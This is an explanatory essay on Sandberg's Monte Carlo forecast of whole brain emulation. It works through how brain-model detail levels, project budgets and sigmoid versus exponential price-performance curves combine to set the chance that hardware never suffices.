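# The chance that whole brain emulation never arrives because computing power falls short, under different Moore's law scenarios

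## What it would mean for computing power to fall short for good

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a working copy of a particular human brain on a computer. A laboratory would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a software model, and run the model so that it behaves essentially like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the idea in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap that followed a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and researchers in the field still use their definitions. Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain.

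Whole brain emulation would require a very powerful computer. A dollar has bought more and more computing over the decades, and forecasts of emulation usually assume this trend will continue until such a computer is affordable. If the trend stops too early, the computer will remain unaffordable and emulation will never arrive, however good the scanners and the neuroscience become. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) found that the hardware never becomes good enough in 20% of simulation runs with one historical dataset on computing and in 51% with another. If the trend never levels off, the figure is zero.

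### Copying the workings as well as the behaviour

The word "emulation" comes from computer science. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces what the processor and memory do with the stored bits, but does not model the currents in the circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the term to brains. In their usage, a simulation mimics outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal process that produces them, at some chosen level of detail.

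*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincing new entries in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the brain that wrote it. An emulation would find the memory where the brain had stored it, or report that it was missing.

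A model can be as large as a human brain without being an emulation. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many as a human brain has, on a Chinese supercomputer. The network was derived from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot pick out individual synapses, so the simulation does not copy any particular person's brain. By the roadmap's standard, a model emulates an individual only if its activity resembles that of the scanned brain more than that of any other brain, and if it preserves most of the person's memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom set aside whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

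### The four preconditions

Sandberg's simulation starts from four things that must all exist before emulation can arrive:

1. enough computing power to run a brain at a sufficiently high resolution;
2. a project with the budget to buy that computing power;
3. a technology that can scan at least one human brain at that resolution;
4. enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model that runs.

Whole brain emulation needs scanning, neuroscience and computing power, so its date depends on whichever is ready last. Scanning and neuroscience are both far from ready. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. Inferring what a neuron does from its structure is still an unsolved problem, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and most existing wiring maps lack the molecular information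 that would help.

In Sandberg's simulation, only computing power can fall short for good. Scanning and neuroscience have random but finite delays, so both always arrive eventually. A sceptic might expect one of them to fail before the hardware does, and Sandberg acknowledges that it is optimistic to assume that the problem of interpreting the scan has a solution. The 20% and the 51% are therefore the chances that hardware prevents emulation if everything else works out.

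### The level of detail nobody has settled

The computing power needed to emulate a brain depends on how detailed the model must be. A model can represent the brain as a few hundred interacting regions, as billions of neurons, or as individual molecules, and each finer level takes more computing power to run. The adequate model that needs the least computing power is the coarsest one that still reproduces the brain's behaviour.

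Whether a coarse model can emulate a brain depends on what physicists call scale separation. In a digital computer, the logic operations are separate enough from the underlying electric currents that an emulator can track the ones and zeros and ignore the electrons. In a turbulent fluid, small eddies feed into large ones, so no one can predict the large ones without simulating the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has a usable cut-off somewhere between the atom and the whole organ. It might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry, or lower, where concentrations of a substance could replace its individual molecules.

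Their roadmap ranks eleven levels of detail, from whole modules at level 1 to quantum states at level 11. For eight of them, it estimates how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s, the usual measure of a computer's speed at arithmetic) are needed to emulate one human brain in real time. Each estimate is based on the number of parts multiplied by the computation each part takes at every time step, and is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

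| Level | What the model keeps track of | Requirement (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of populations of neurons | 10^15 |
| 4 | Individual neurons and their spikes | 10^18 |
| 5 | Electrophysiology: voltages, currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10^22 |
| 6 | Also metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10^25 |
| 7 | Also proteins and gene expression | 10^26 |
| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 |
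| 9 | Also where in the cell the complexes sit | 10^30 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^43 |

An informal poll at the Oxford workshop pointed to levels 4 to 6 as the detail an emulation would need. Two participants thought a more abstract model might be enough, and two thought early emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9. Even within the favoured range, emulating a brain at level 6 takes ten million times as much computing power as at level 4.

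Eighteen years later, in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who works on mapping brain wiring, says there is still no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. Davy Deng, in the same laboratory, points to the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists have its complete wiring diagram, but nobody has reproduced its brain activity on a computer, and Deng concludes that wiring alone does not carry enough information.

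Mandelbaum (2022) takes this argument further in *Everything and More*. Neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, change how neurons respond and can switch entire circuits on or off, and in the worm they act on every neuron and synapse. This is a strong argument against copying only the wiring, but a weaker one for emulating the brain at the most detailed levels in the table, because level 5 already includes the state of modulation and level 6 adds the concentrations of the chemicals.

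A more radical doubt is whether a model can leave out the detail below any cut-off. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes Milinkovic and Aru's view that biological computation is "scale-inseparable", meaning that processes from ion channels up to brain-wide rhythms are so tightly coupled that changing activity at one scale alters the whole computation. Their view concerns consciousness, but if the same held for behaviour, a faithful model might have to go down to the molecules, or might not exist at all.

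Zanichelli and colleagues regard how much detail an emulation needs as a strictly empirical question. They propose to answer it first in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can collect data on structure, activity and chemistry from the same animal and see which details a model can do without. Until somebody does this, any forecast has to treat the computing requirement as a range spanning many orders of magnitude.

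### Computing per dollar, with and without a ceiling

A project's computing power depends on its budget and on price-performance, the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. The supercomputer El Capitan performs more than 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical price for a machine of its kind. That comes to about 2.5 billion FLOP/s per dollar. On paper, one such machine meets the requirement at level 4, while level 5 would take several thousand.

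Forecasters often call the growth of price-performance "Moore's law", though the original law concerned the number of transistors on a chip. Whether computing power falls short for good depends heavily on the curve they fit to this growth. An exponential curve grows by the same percentage every year for ever. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, climbs steeply for a while and then flattens out below a ceiling, which means that the cost of a given amount of computing never falls below some minimum.

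Suppose that a dollar buys 10^10 FLOP/s today. On the exponential curve this figure grows tenfold every decade. On the sigmoid it grows faster at first, then levels off at 5 × 10^13. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.)

| Years from now | Exponential (FLOP/s per dollar) | Sigmoid (FLOP/s per dollar) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| 10 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| 20 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
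| 30 | 10^13 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 60 | 10^16 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 240 | 10^34 | 5 × 10^13 |

If emulating a brain requires level 5, a project with $1 billion must wait until a dollar buys 10^13 FLOP/s. That takes 20 years on the sigmoid and 30 on the exponential, so the sigmoid gets there first despite its ceiling. If emulation requires level 6, a dollar must buy 10^16 FLOP/s, which the exponential reaches in 60 years and the sigmoid never reaches. With a budget of $1 million, the sigmoid falls short even at level 5.

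The general condition for "never" is short:

highest price-performance ever reached × budget < requirement

If the left-hand side grows exponentially, it has no upper limit and eventually meets any finite requirement, including the 10^43 FLOP/s of level 10 (in year 240 in the example). Sandberg and Bostrom made this kind of projection in 2008 and estimated that a $1 million machine could run a brain molecule by molecule in 2111 or 2201, depending on whether they extrapolated from supercomputers or ordinary computers. They also noted that a tenfold error in the requirement shifts the date by only about five years, so the exact numbers hardly matter. But if computing power has a ceiling, a tenfold difference in the requirement can determine whether anyone ever runs the emulation.

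The requirement assumes that the emulation runs in real time, so that one second for the emulation takes one second on the clock. A slower emulation needs proportionally less computing power. In the example, the project stuck at level 6 is short by a factor of 200, so it could still run the emulation at a two-hundredth of normal speed, and each day of the emulation's life would take more than half a year. Sandberg's simulation leaves out slower emulations, so "never" in its results means never in real time.

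### Impossible, late and never affordable

Some critics hold that emulation is impossible in principle. Brains might do something that no computer can calculate. There might also be no scale below which a simulation can ignore the brain's details, which would make emulation infeasible even according to the roadmap. Mandelbaum adds that if consciousness depends on the specific biology of neurons, a perfect functional copy could lack it. Cheaper computing would not solve any of these problems. Sandberg leaves these possibilities out of the simulation, reasoning that nobody can estimate their probability.

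The roadmap separates these worries from a more mundane assumption, which it calls simulation tractability, that someone can build a computer able to run the model. The two overlap at the bottom of the table. Mandelbaum writes that if emulation required molecule-for-molecule duplication, it would be unworkable as engineering well into the future and "possibly computationally intractable". This objection is about the size of the computer, and a large enough one would overcome it.

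Other sources claim only that emulation is a long way off. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an optimistic essay by the standards of the field, expects the first human brain on a computer "likely in the next few decades". A forum post, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, also puts it decades away unless artificial general intelligence comes first. It estimates that each emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, which a rich government or company could afford.

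Late arrival is easy to confuse with no arrival because forecasts often give a date without its condition. Sandberg's best-known result is a 50% chance of emulation before 2064 "if it ever arrives". Mandelbaum reports it as a 50% confidence that emulation will arise by 2064, without mentioning the runs of Sandberg's model in which the hardware never suffices.

Computing power falls short for good if computing stops getting cheaper before any project can afford a machine able to emulate a brain. This could happen even if brains are computable, the scan is finished and the model is correct. A project's budget therefore matters as much as the limit on computing power per dollar. Sandberg's budgets run from $1 million to $1 billion. With the same hardware, a society willing to spend $1 trillion on a single brain could meet a computing requirement a thousand times higher than the richest project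 in the simulation could.

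## The 2014 simulation and its three answers

A forecast of whole brain emulation has to combine several unknown quantities: the level of detail, the budget, the future price of computing, and the time that scanning and neuroscience will take. Sandberg used a Monte Carlo simulation, which generated 100,000 scenarios by drawing a random value for each unknown from a plausible range and calculating the outcome. The share of scenarios in which the hardware never suffices is the simulation's chance of "never", and the dates in the remaining scenarios form its forecast of arrival.

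### One run, step by step

For each run, Sandberg first draws a level of detail from a bell curve centred near level 5 (electrophysiology), in line with the consensus of the Oxford workshop, with a standard deviation of one level. About two thirds of the draws fall within one level of the centre, and about one in forty is more than two levels finer. Near the centre, a shift of one level changes the computing power required by a factor of at least a thousand.

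The level of emulation determines the required computing power, C. Sandberg counts only processing speed, not memory, because enough storage for a given level will very likely exist many years before enough processing power does.

The second draw is the budget, B, which lies between $1 million and $1 billion. Sandberg draws it evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a third of the runs get between $1 million and $10 million, a third between $10 million and $100 million, and a third between $100 million and $1 billion. The median project has about $32 million. If he had drawn evenly in dollars, the median would have been about $500 million. The $1 billion maximum is about what the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost, including development, according to a report on brain computation from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving.

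The hardware curve, M(t), gives the price-performance of computing in year t. Sandberg randomly draws N points with replacement from a historical dataset of N points, so some points repeat and others drop out. He then fits a sigmoid to the sample. Each run uses a new draw, which gives a different curve. The method makes no assumption about the technology behind the curve, so it covers exotic future hardware as well as better chips.

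The curves fitted to the resampled data differ only modestly over past decades but enormously in their forecasts, because data that are still rising steeply contain little information about where the rise will end. Two sigmoids can fit the same decades almost equally well and level off at very different heights.

The run then compares supply with requirement, using a method that Toby Ord suggested to Sandberg:

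hardware date = first year in which M(t) × B ≥ C

If the curve levels off too low, no such year exists and the run counts as a "never".

The simulation dates scanning and neuroscience separately. Sandberg assumes that at some point in the 30 years after 2014, researchers will move from small exploratory scans to an industrial effort to scan whole brains. Scanning succeeds after a delay drawn from a bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of ten years, with negative draws made positive. He bases the ten-year figure on a comparison with the effort to map the human genome. The neuroscience delay starts from the same date but varies much more, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg calls it the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can tell which past projects resemble the problem of interpreting a scan until the work is well under way.

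The latest of the three dates is the run's arrival date.

Suppose a hypothetical run draws level 5, which requires 10^22 FLOP/s, and a budget of $100 million. The project can afford its computer once a dollar buys 10^14 FLOP/s, which happens in 2061 on this run's curve. Scanning is ready in 2041 and neuroscience in 2055, so hardware is the last of the three to be ready, and emulation arrives in 2061.

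### Results under three hardware projections

Sandberg ran the model with three projections of computing power and kept the other inputs unchanged. Two projections are sigmoids, one fitted to data from Koh and Magee and the other to data from Nordhaus. The third is an exponential. The dates in the table cover only the runs in which emulation arrives. A quarter of those runs have succeeded by the first date, half by the second and three quarters by the third.

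| | Koh–Magee sigmoid | Nordhaus sigmoid | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware never suffices | 20% | 51% | 0% |
| A quarter arrive by | 2053 | 2047 | 2101 |
| Half arrive by | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Three quarters arrive by | 2080 | 2074 | 2129 |
| Arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | not reported |
| Price-performance in 2100, median | 7.7 × 10^20 | 6.4 × 10^8 | not reported |
| Price-performance in 2100, 90% range | 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46 | 77,000 to 4.9 × 10^18 | not reported |

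The Koh–Magee price-performance figures are in MIPS per dollar, and the Nordhaus figures are in millions of "standardised operations" per second per dollar. The difference between these units is far too small to explain the trillionfold gap between the medians. Nearly all the sigmoids have largely levelled off by 2100, so these figures are close to the ceilings.

The medians roughly explain the 51%. Multiplying the median Nordhaus ceiling by the median budget gives about 2 × 10^22 operations per second, and level 5 requires 10^22. A typical project therefore has only about twice the computing power it needs. A slightly smaller budget, a slightly lower ceiling or a brain that needs slightly more computing power can be enough to make it fail, which is why about half of the runs fail.

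On the Koh–Magee data, the typical project exceeds its computing requirement by twelve orders of magnitude, so failures come from the low end of a very wide range. The 90% range for MIPS per dollar spans 37 orders of magnitude, and its upper end, 3.0 × 10^46, is physically absurd. Sandberg cites a theoretical limit of about 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram of matter, so one dollar would have to buy about 300 kilograms of computer running at that limit. The curves that reach such values barely affect the estimated chance that emulation never arrives, because those runs would still succeed if a more realistic ceiling on computing power were many orders of magnitude lower.

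It is not obvious how a fifth of all runs could fail, since even a curve at the low end, the 5th percentile, would give a project with $32 million about 4 × 10^22 operations per second, which is enough for level 5. The explanation may be that many ceilings cluster just above that low end, or that the finer levels carry more weight than the description of the inputs suggests.

A third possibility is a mix-up of units. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it requires more than 10^27 MIPS, "roughly proteome level simulations". But 10^27 MIPS is 10^33 operations per second, and the roadmap puts the protein level at 10^26 FLOP/s. The remark makes sense if the figure is in FLOP/s. The slip may affect only the label, but if it also affected the comparison between hardware and requirement, the simulation would have required a million times too much computing, and the 20% would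 be too high. The Nordhaus result counts against this explanation because it comes out about right without any such error.

### Why the headline moved from 51% to 20%

Versions 1.0 and 1.1 of the paper used the Nordhaus data. Version 1.2 switched to Koh and Magee, moved the Nordhaus results to an appendix and added the exponential. The switch to a different record of past computing performance lowered the chance of "never" from 51% to 20% and moved the median date from 2059 to 2064. Sandberg's assumptions about brains, budgets and scanning did not cause these changes.

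Sandberg observes that the Nordhaus data produce slightly earlier emulation but a more pessimistic long run, with a higher chance that emulation never arrives. Selection probably explains part of the earlier dates. The runs that fail tend to be those where emulation needs a lot of computing power and budgets are small. Many of them would have succeeded late if computing power had grown further, so excluding them makes the median date earlier.

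Sandberg concludes that other data sources and curve fits "do not change the conclusions drastically". This is fair for the dates from the two sigmoids, whose medians are only five years apart. The claim is hard to accept for the chance of "never", which more than halved, or for the exponential, which moves the median by half a century.

Like Mandelbaum, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the 50% chance by 2064 without mentioning that it excludes the failed runs. Including them lowers the chance to about 40%. The paper also credits the 50% figure to the 2008 roadmap.

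### Why the curve without a ceiling gives the latest dates

The exponential scenario has no ceiling, so its chance of "never" is zero by construction, but its median date is 2115, about fifty years later than in either sigmoid scenario.

The reason is that computing per dollar improved faster after 2000 than before. A sigmoid can follow this speed-up, continue the fast growth for some decades and then flatten. An exponential has a single growth rate for the whole period, so its fitted rate falls between those of the slow and fast decades, and the forecast continues at that rate, which is slower than recent growth.

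Suppose a dollar bought ten times more computing every ten years for four decades, and then ten times more every four years for one decade. Price-performance would have risen by 6.5 factors of ten in fifty years, or tenfold every 7.7 years on average. A project that needs ten more tenfold increases would wait 40 years at the recent pace but 77 years at the average. A line fitted to all fifty years would also pass below the newest machines, which would add to the projected wait.

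Sandberg calls the exponential projection "far more conservative about hardware improvement". Slightly less than a quarter of its runs have succeeded by 2100. The Nordhaus projection has a higher success rate than that by 2074, although more than half of its runs never succeed. Through 2100, the exponential projection is therefore the most pessimistic of the three, even though its hardware always becomes sufficient eventually.

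A forecaster could get a steeper exponential by splitting the history into periods and extending only the latest one. Sandberg was wary of this because the forecaster chooses the breakpoint, and one placed near the end of the data allows almost any growth rate. Faster exponentials would make the hardware affordable sooner, so more of the dates would depend on scanning and neuroscience. He reports that curves that accelerate over time, such as double exponentials and hyperbolas, give roughly the same result. The chance of "never" stays at zero in all these cases because none of the curves has a ceiling.

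The 0% therefore follows from the choice of curve, while the 20% and the 51% also depend on the data. The data cannot show which family of curves is right, because any levelling-off would lie mostly in the future. Sandberg calls the sigmoid a pessimistic assumption. It assumes that physical limits imply a minimum economic cost per operation, which he says is "not obviously true".

### What held the runs up

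Sandberg also recorded which of the three technologies arrived last. On the Koh–Magee data it was hardware in 56% of cases, scanning in 8% and neuroscience in 35%. On the Nordhaus data the figures were 32%, 17% and 51%. These shares must refer only to successful runs, because hardware never suffices in 51% of all Nordhaus runs, more than the 32% in which it comes last. For the exponential, Sandberg gives no percentages and says only that hardware generally comes last.

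Rescaling the shares to cover all runs, failures included, gives a different picture:

| Share of all runs | Koh–Magee | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware never suffices | 20% | 51% |
| Emulation arrives, hardware last | 45% | 16% |
| Emulation arrives, scanning last | 6% | 8% |
| Emulation arrives, neuroscience last | 28% | 25% |

(The first column adds up to 99% because of rounding.)

Hardware delays or prevents emulation in 65% of runs with the Koh–Magee data and 67% with the Nordhaus data. Most of the hardware-limited projects eventually get a powerful enough computer on the Koh–Magee curves, but most never do on the lower Nordhaus curves. Some of the successes come very late, because the curve reaches the required computing power just before it levels off.

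How much warning there would be depends on what arrives last. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for a computer powerful enough to emulate a human. If neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough could be sudden, perhaps long after outsiders had dismissed the field.

It also affects how much spare computing power exists when emulation arrives. Sandberg calls this overshoot and measures it as the number of human emulations that $1 million could run. When hardware is the bottleneck, the overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, because the first successful project spends between $1 million and $1 billion on a single brain. In a quarter of the other runs, $1 million could run several billion emulations or more, and in a tenth it could run 10^16. Sandberg is unsure how seriously to take such figures. Like the failures, they result from a range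 of ceilings so wide that computing power can end up absurdly abundant or permanently short.

Events since 2014 are better evidence about when emulation might arrive than about the chance that it never does. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that everyone who works specifically on brain emulation could fit into a single workshop room. It puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. That does not look like the industrial scanning effort in Sandberg's model. If his start dates are spread evenly over the 30 years, the effort was under way before 2026 in about 40% of the runs. A later start would delay the scanning and neuroscience, so hardware would be the last to arrive less often. Emulation would still never arrive in the runs where the hardware never suffices.

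### What the model leaves out

Sandberg writes that the 20% "should not be taken as a serious bound on probability of WBE" (whole brain emulation). He describes it as an implication of current guesses in computational neuroscience and trends in computing, and says that many of the inputs are his own guesses. Using 100,000 runs reduces the random sampling error in the 20% to about a tenth of a percentage point, but it doesn't reduce the errors in the inputs.

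Several omissions make "never" look more likely than it should:

- **Slow emulations.** Every run requires real-time speed, although some of the failed projects could afford a slower emulation.
- **Better algorithms.** The requirement at each level of detail stays fixed for all time. If programmers found a way to get the same behaviour from a hundredth of the operations, the effect would be the same as a ceiling a hundred times higher.
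- **Larger budgets.** No project spends more than $1 billion, however rich the world becomes and however close the goal is. Sandberg suggests replacing his range with real data on research funding. At 2% growth a year, a budget that kept pace with the economy would rise a thousandfold in about 350 years, which is a short time compared with "never".

A factor of ten has the same effect on the result whether it comes from patience, better software or more money. The spread of the ceilings gives a rough estimate of that effect. On the Koh–Magee data, about twelve factors of ten separate the 5th percentile from the median, so each factor covers about four percentage points of the curves. Easing the computing requirement a thousandfold might therefore cut the 20% by about half. The Nordhaus ceilings are closer together, so the same change could take 15 to 35 percentage points off the 51%.

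However, the simulation makes emulation look more affordable than it would be, because it includes the cost of the computer but not of the electricity. Sandberg estimated the power demand separately by extending the historical trend in computations per unit of energy. He found that most emulations would use far more power than a biological brain, and some would use more than the world's electricity production in 2010. After 2050, many of his efficiency curves reach or pass the Landauer limit, the minimum heat a computer must give off whenever it erases a bit of information. Beyond that point, efficiency can keep improving only if computers avoid erasing information, a technique called reversible computing.

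At room temperature, with one bit erased per operation, the limit is about 30 watts for a brain emulated at level 5, which is close to what a real brain uses. At level 9 it is about 3 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. Real arithmetic erases many more bits per operation, which raises both figures. Cooling the computer from 300 to 3 degrees above absolute zero lowers the limit only a hundredfold, and the cooling itself takes energy. If the budgets had to cover electricity, more runs would fail, particularly those with finer models. Sandberg also draws the energy and hardware curves independently, although he expects them to be positively correlated in practice.

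The simulation's probability of "never" includes only the chance that hardware falls short. The chances that brains are not computable or that nobody can interpret the scan would add to it. Sandberg also leaves out the cost of scanning, so no project in the simulation runs out of money before it has a brain to simulate.

Sandberg suggests two more changes whose effect is harder to predict. He thinks the uncertainty about Moore's law should grow with the length of the forecast, which would produce more very low and very high ceilings. He also asks for a new calibration with more recent processor data. Switching from Nordhaus's data to Koh and Magee's changed the result by 31 percentage points, so another decade of price data could plausibly change it a lot again.

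## How brain complexity and the limit on computing combine

Only three numbers decide whether a run of the simulation ends in "never": the requirement, the ceiling and the budget. Emulation never arrives if

requirement > ceiling × budget

These numbers cover dozens of orders of magnitude, so it is easier to work with their base-10 logarithms, which count factors of ten (the logarithm of 10^22 is 22). Logarithms also turn the multiplication into an addition:

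log requirement > log ceiling + log budget

The project's margin is log ceiling + log budget − log requirement. If the margin is negative, emulation never arrives. The chance of "never" is the probability that random draws of the three quantities give a negative margin.

Suppose that a dollar never buys more than 10^15 FLOP/s and that a project has $100 million. If emulation requires level 5, the margin is 15 + 8 − 22 = 1, so the project can eventually afford ten times the computing power it needs. If emulation requires level 6, the margin is 15 + 8 − 25 = −2, so the project can afford at most a hundredth of what it needs. It could afford just enough if its budget were a hundred times larger, if the limit on FLOP/s per dollar were a hundred times higher, or if a program could do the same work with a hundredth of the operations.

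Changing the budget, the computing requirement or the ceiling by a factor of ten has an effect of the same size, but the three are not equally uncertain. Sandberg's budgets span 3 factors of ten. Nearly all of his runs fall between levels 3 and 7, whose requirements span 11 factors of ten. The ceilings vary most, with a 90% range of about 14 factors of ten on the Nordhaus data and 37 on the Koh–Magee data. The budget therefore matters least in the simulation, and the ceiling usually matters most.

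### Why typical values mislead

Reliability engineers face the same problem when they ask whether a part will break, because a part fails if the stress on it exceeds its strength, and they know neither exactly. *Unit Shiha Distribution and its Applications to Engineering and Medical Data* (2026) gives the usual definition of reliability as the probability that strength exceeds stress, where the two vary independently. For emulation, the stress is the computing power it requires, and the strength is the most computing power that a project can ever buy.

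The chance of failure depends on how far the distribution of the computing power needed to emulate a brain overlaps with the distribution of the limit on computing power. Even if the average limit is twice the average requirement, there is a substantial chance of failure unless both distributions are much narrower than a factor of ten.

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows how large an error can result from multiplying typical values of uncertain factors. In its toy example, the chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10^−44. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy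 is empty 21% of the time.

Recombining published estimates of the real factors produced a similar pattern. The median result was 100 detectable civilisations in the galaxy, but 30% of the results were below one.

The Koh–Magee scenario works the same way. A fifth of the runs fail, even though the median project has a margin of about 12. Multiplying the medians would therefore wrongly suggest that hardware could not prevent emulation.

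### What each level would cost at three ceilings

Dividing the computing power needed to emulate one brain by the ceiling on computing power per dollar gives the lowest price the hardware could ever reach. The grid below shows this price for levels 4 to 10. It is an illustration based on Sandberg's published figures, not a rerun of his model.

The three ceilings are price-performance values for 2100. Some of the simulated curves rise a little further after that, so the prices may be slightly too high. In the grid, one instruction, or one of Nordhaus's standardised operations, also counts as one floating-point operation.

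| Level | Requirement (FLOP/s) | Koh–Magee median | Koh–Magee 5th percentile | Nordhaus median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^18 | under 1 cent | $770 | $1,600 |
| 5 | 10^22 | under 1 cent | $7.7 million | $16 million |
| 6 | 10^25 | 1 cent | $7.7 billion | $16 billion |
| 7 | 10^26 | 13 cents | $77 billion | $160 billion |
| 8 | 10^27 | $1.30 | $770 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| 9 | 10^30 | $1,300 | $770 trillion | $1.6 quadrillion |
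| 10 | 10^43 | $13 quadrillion | $8 × 10^27 | $2 × 10^28 |

At the Koh–Magee median, $1 million buys almost 10^33 operations per second, which is more than enough for every level up to 9. Only level 10, which simulates individual molecules, is out of reach, at a cost of roughly a hundred times the world's annual economic output.

These prices cover only hardware, and the low ones are doubtful. If each operation erased one bit at room temperature, a dollar's worth of hardware at those low prices would give off at least 2 megawatts of heat.

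At the Koh–Magee 5th percentile, a project needs about $8 million to run level 5 and cannot run level 6 even with Sandberg's maximum of $1 billion. The Nordhaus median is about half this 5th percentile, so level 5 costs about twice as much, $16 million, and level 6 costs about $16 billion.

This is the main reason the two datasets give such different answers. On the Koh–Magee data, only one curve in twenty levels off as low as the 5th percentile, compared with more than half on the Nordhaus data.

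Reaching even these low ceilings would take a lot of progress. The Nordhaus median is about 250,000 times the price-performance of El Capitan, and the Koh–Magee 5th percentile is about 500,000 times. The Nordhaus 5th percentile, at 7.7 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar, is only about 30 times better than El Capitan. At that ceiling, a project would need $13 million for level 4 and $130 billion for level 5.

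The grid also shows why the Nordhaus answer is near a half. Rounding Sandberg's bell curve to whole levels puts 38% of runs at level 5, 24% each at levels 4 and 6, and about 6% each at levels 3 and 7. Suppose every run had exactly the Nordhaus median ceiling. Every project at level 4 or coarser would succeed, because even $1 million is far more than enough, while every project at level 6 or finer would fail. At level 5, the 40% of projects with less than $16 million would fail. In total, about 46% of runs would end in "never".

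If every run had the median Koh–Magee ceiling on computing power, practically none would fall short of what whole brain emulation requires. The risk on the Koh–Magee data therefore comes from uncertainty about the ceiling. On the Nordhaus data, there would be a risk even without that uncertainty.

### The chance of "never" at each level

A rough calculation can turn these prices into probabilities by assuming that the logarithm of the ceiling follows a lopsided bell curve. The lower half of the curve matches Sandberg's median and 5th percentile, and the wider upper half matches his median and 95th percentile. Budgets vary from $1 million to $1 billion, as in the simulation. The real distribution may have a different shape, so the results show only the direction and rough size of each effect.

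| If emulation requires | Chance of "never", Koh–Magee | Chance of "never", Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | 1% | 4% |
| Level 5 | 4% | 43% |
| Level 6 | 10% | 67% |
| Level 7 | 12% | 73% |
| Level 8 | 15% | 78% |
| Level 9 | 27% | 90% |
| Level 10 | 71% | almost 100% |

If neuroscientists showed that level 4 is detailed enough, the chance that emulation never arrives would be low on both datasets. If they showed that an emulation has to include proteins (level 7), that chance would be about one in eight on the Koh–Magee data and nearly three in four on the Nordhaus data.

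On the Nordhaus data, the chance that emulation never arrives rises most between levels 4 and 5. The computing requirement grows 10,000-fold between those levels, crossing the range where most of the ceilings on computing power lie. Levels 6, 7 and 8 are only a factor of ten apart, so finding out which of them emulation needs would change the forecast much less than finding out whether it needs level 4 or level 5.

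The overall chance is an average of these figures, weighted by how likely each level is. With Sandberg's weights, it is 5% on the Koh–Magee data and 39% on the Nordhaus data. The published figures are higher, at 20% and 51%.

Sandberg says only that the average level lies "somewhere on the detailed electrophysiology side", so the centre of the bell curve could be 5.5 rather than 5. That change raises the rough Nordhaus figure to 50%, which closes the gap. It raises the Koh–Magee figure only to 7%, so something else must account for the rest of the Koh–Magee gap.

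If every project had ten times more money, or every ceiling were ten times higher, the total would fall, as the inequality predicts, from 39% to about 31% on the Nordhaus data and from 5% to about 4% on the Koh–Magee data. A thousandfold increase in either would bring the totals down to about 18% and 2%. These figures don't show whether budgets could grow that much, but the Nordhaus result is clearly sensitive to both inputs.

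Sandberg may also be too confident about the level of detail that emulation requires. Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the hardware requirements as radically uncertain, citing the roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which corresponds to levels 3 to 9. A forecaster who thought all seven levels equally likely would put the chance that computing power falls short at about 10% on the Koh–Magee data and 51% on the Nordhaus data. The Koh–Magee figure is double the one from Sandberg's weights because equal weighting gives more probability to the finer levels, which his bell curve almost excludes.

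### Instructions, standardised operations and FLOP/s

The hardware data and the roadmap use different units, and converting between them can shift the margin by a factor of ten or more. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that floating-point speed grows more slowly than MIPS, roughly as MIPS to the power of 0.8 or 0.9. They thought the exponent could rise above 1 if chipmakers focused on numerical work.

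A dollar bought about 1 MIPS in 2007, and the Koh–Magee 5th percentile is a billion times higher. Floating-point speed grows more slowly than MIPS, so over that billionfold increase it would fall behind by a factor of 10 to 100, making every level of emulation more expensive by the same factor.

The correction to the Nordhaus data goes in the opposite direction. Sandberg and Bostrom equate one standardised operation with about 20 additions of 32-bit numbers. If an addition is a fair substitute for a floating-point operation, the Nordhaus prices in the grid are 20 times too high, and level 5 costs about $800,000 at the median ceiling. The chance of "never" at level 5 would then fall from 43% to about 26%.

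Both corrections matter on the Nordhaus data, where the typical margin is only about a factor of two, but neither is large compared with the gap between the two datasets.

### A possible error of a million

There is a much larger discrepancy in Sandberg's remark that emulation is unlikely to be feasible above 10^27 MIPS, "roughly proteome level" (level 7). That figure is ten million times the roadmap's requirement for level 7 and lies between levels 9 and 10, possibly because of a mix-up of units.

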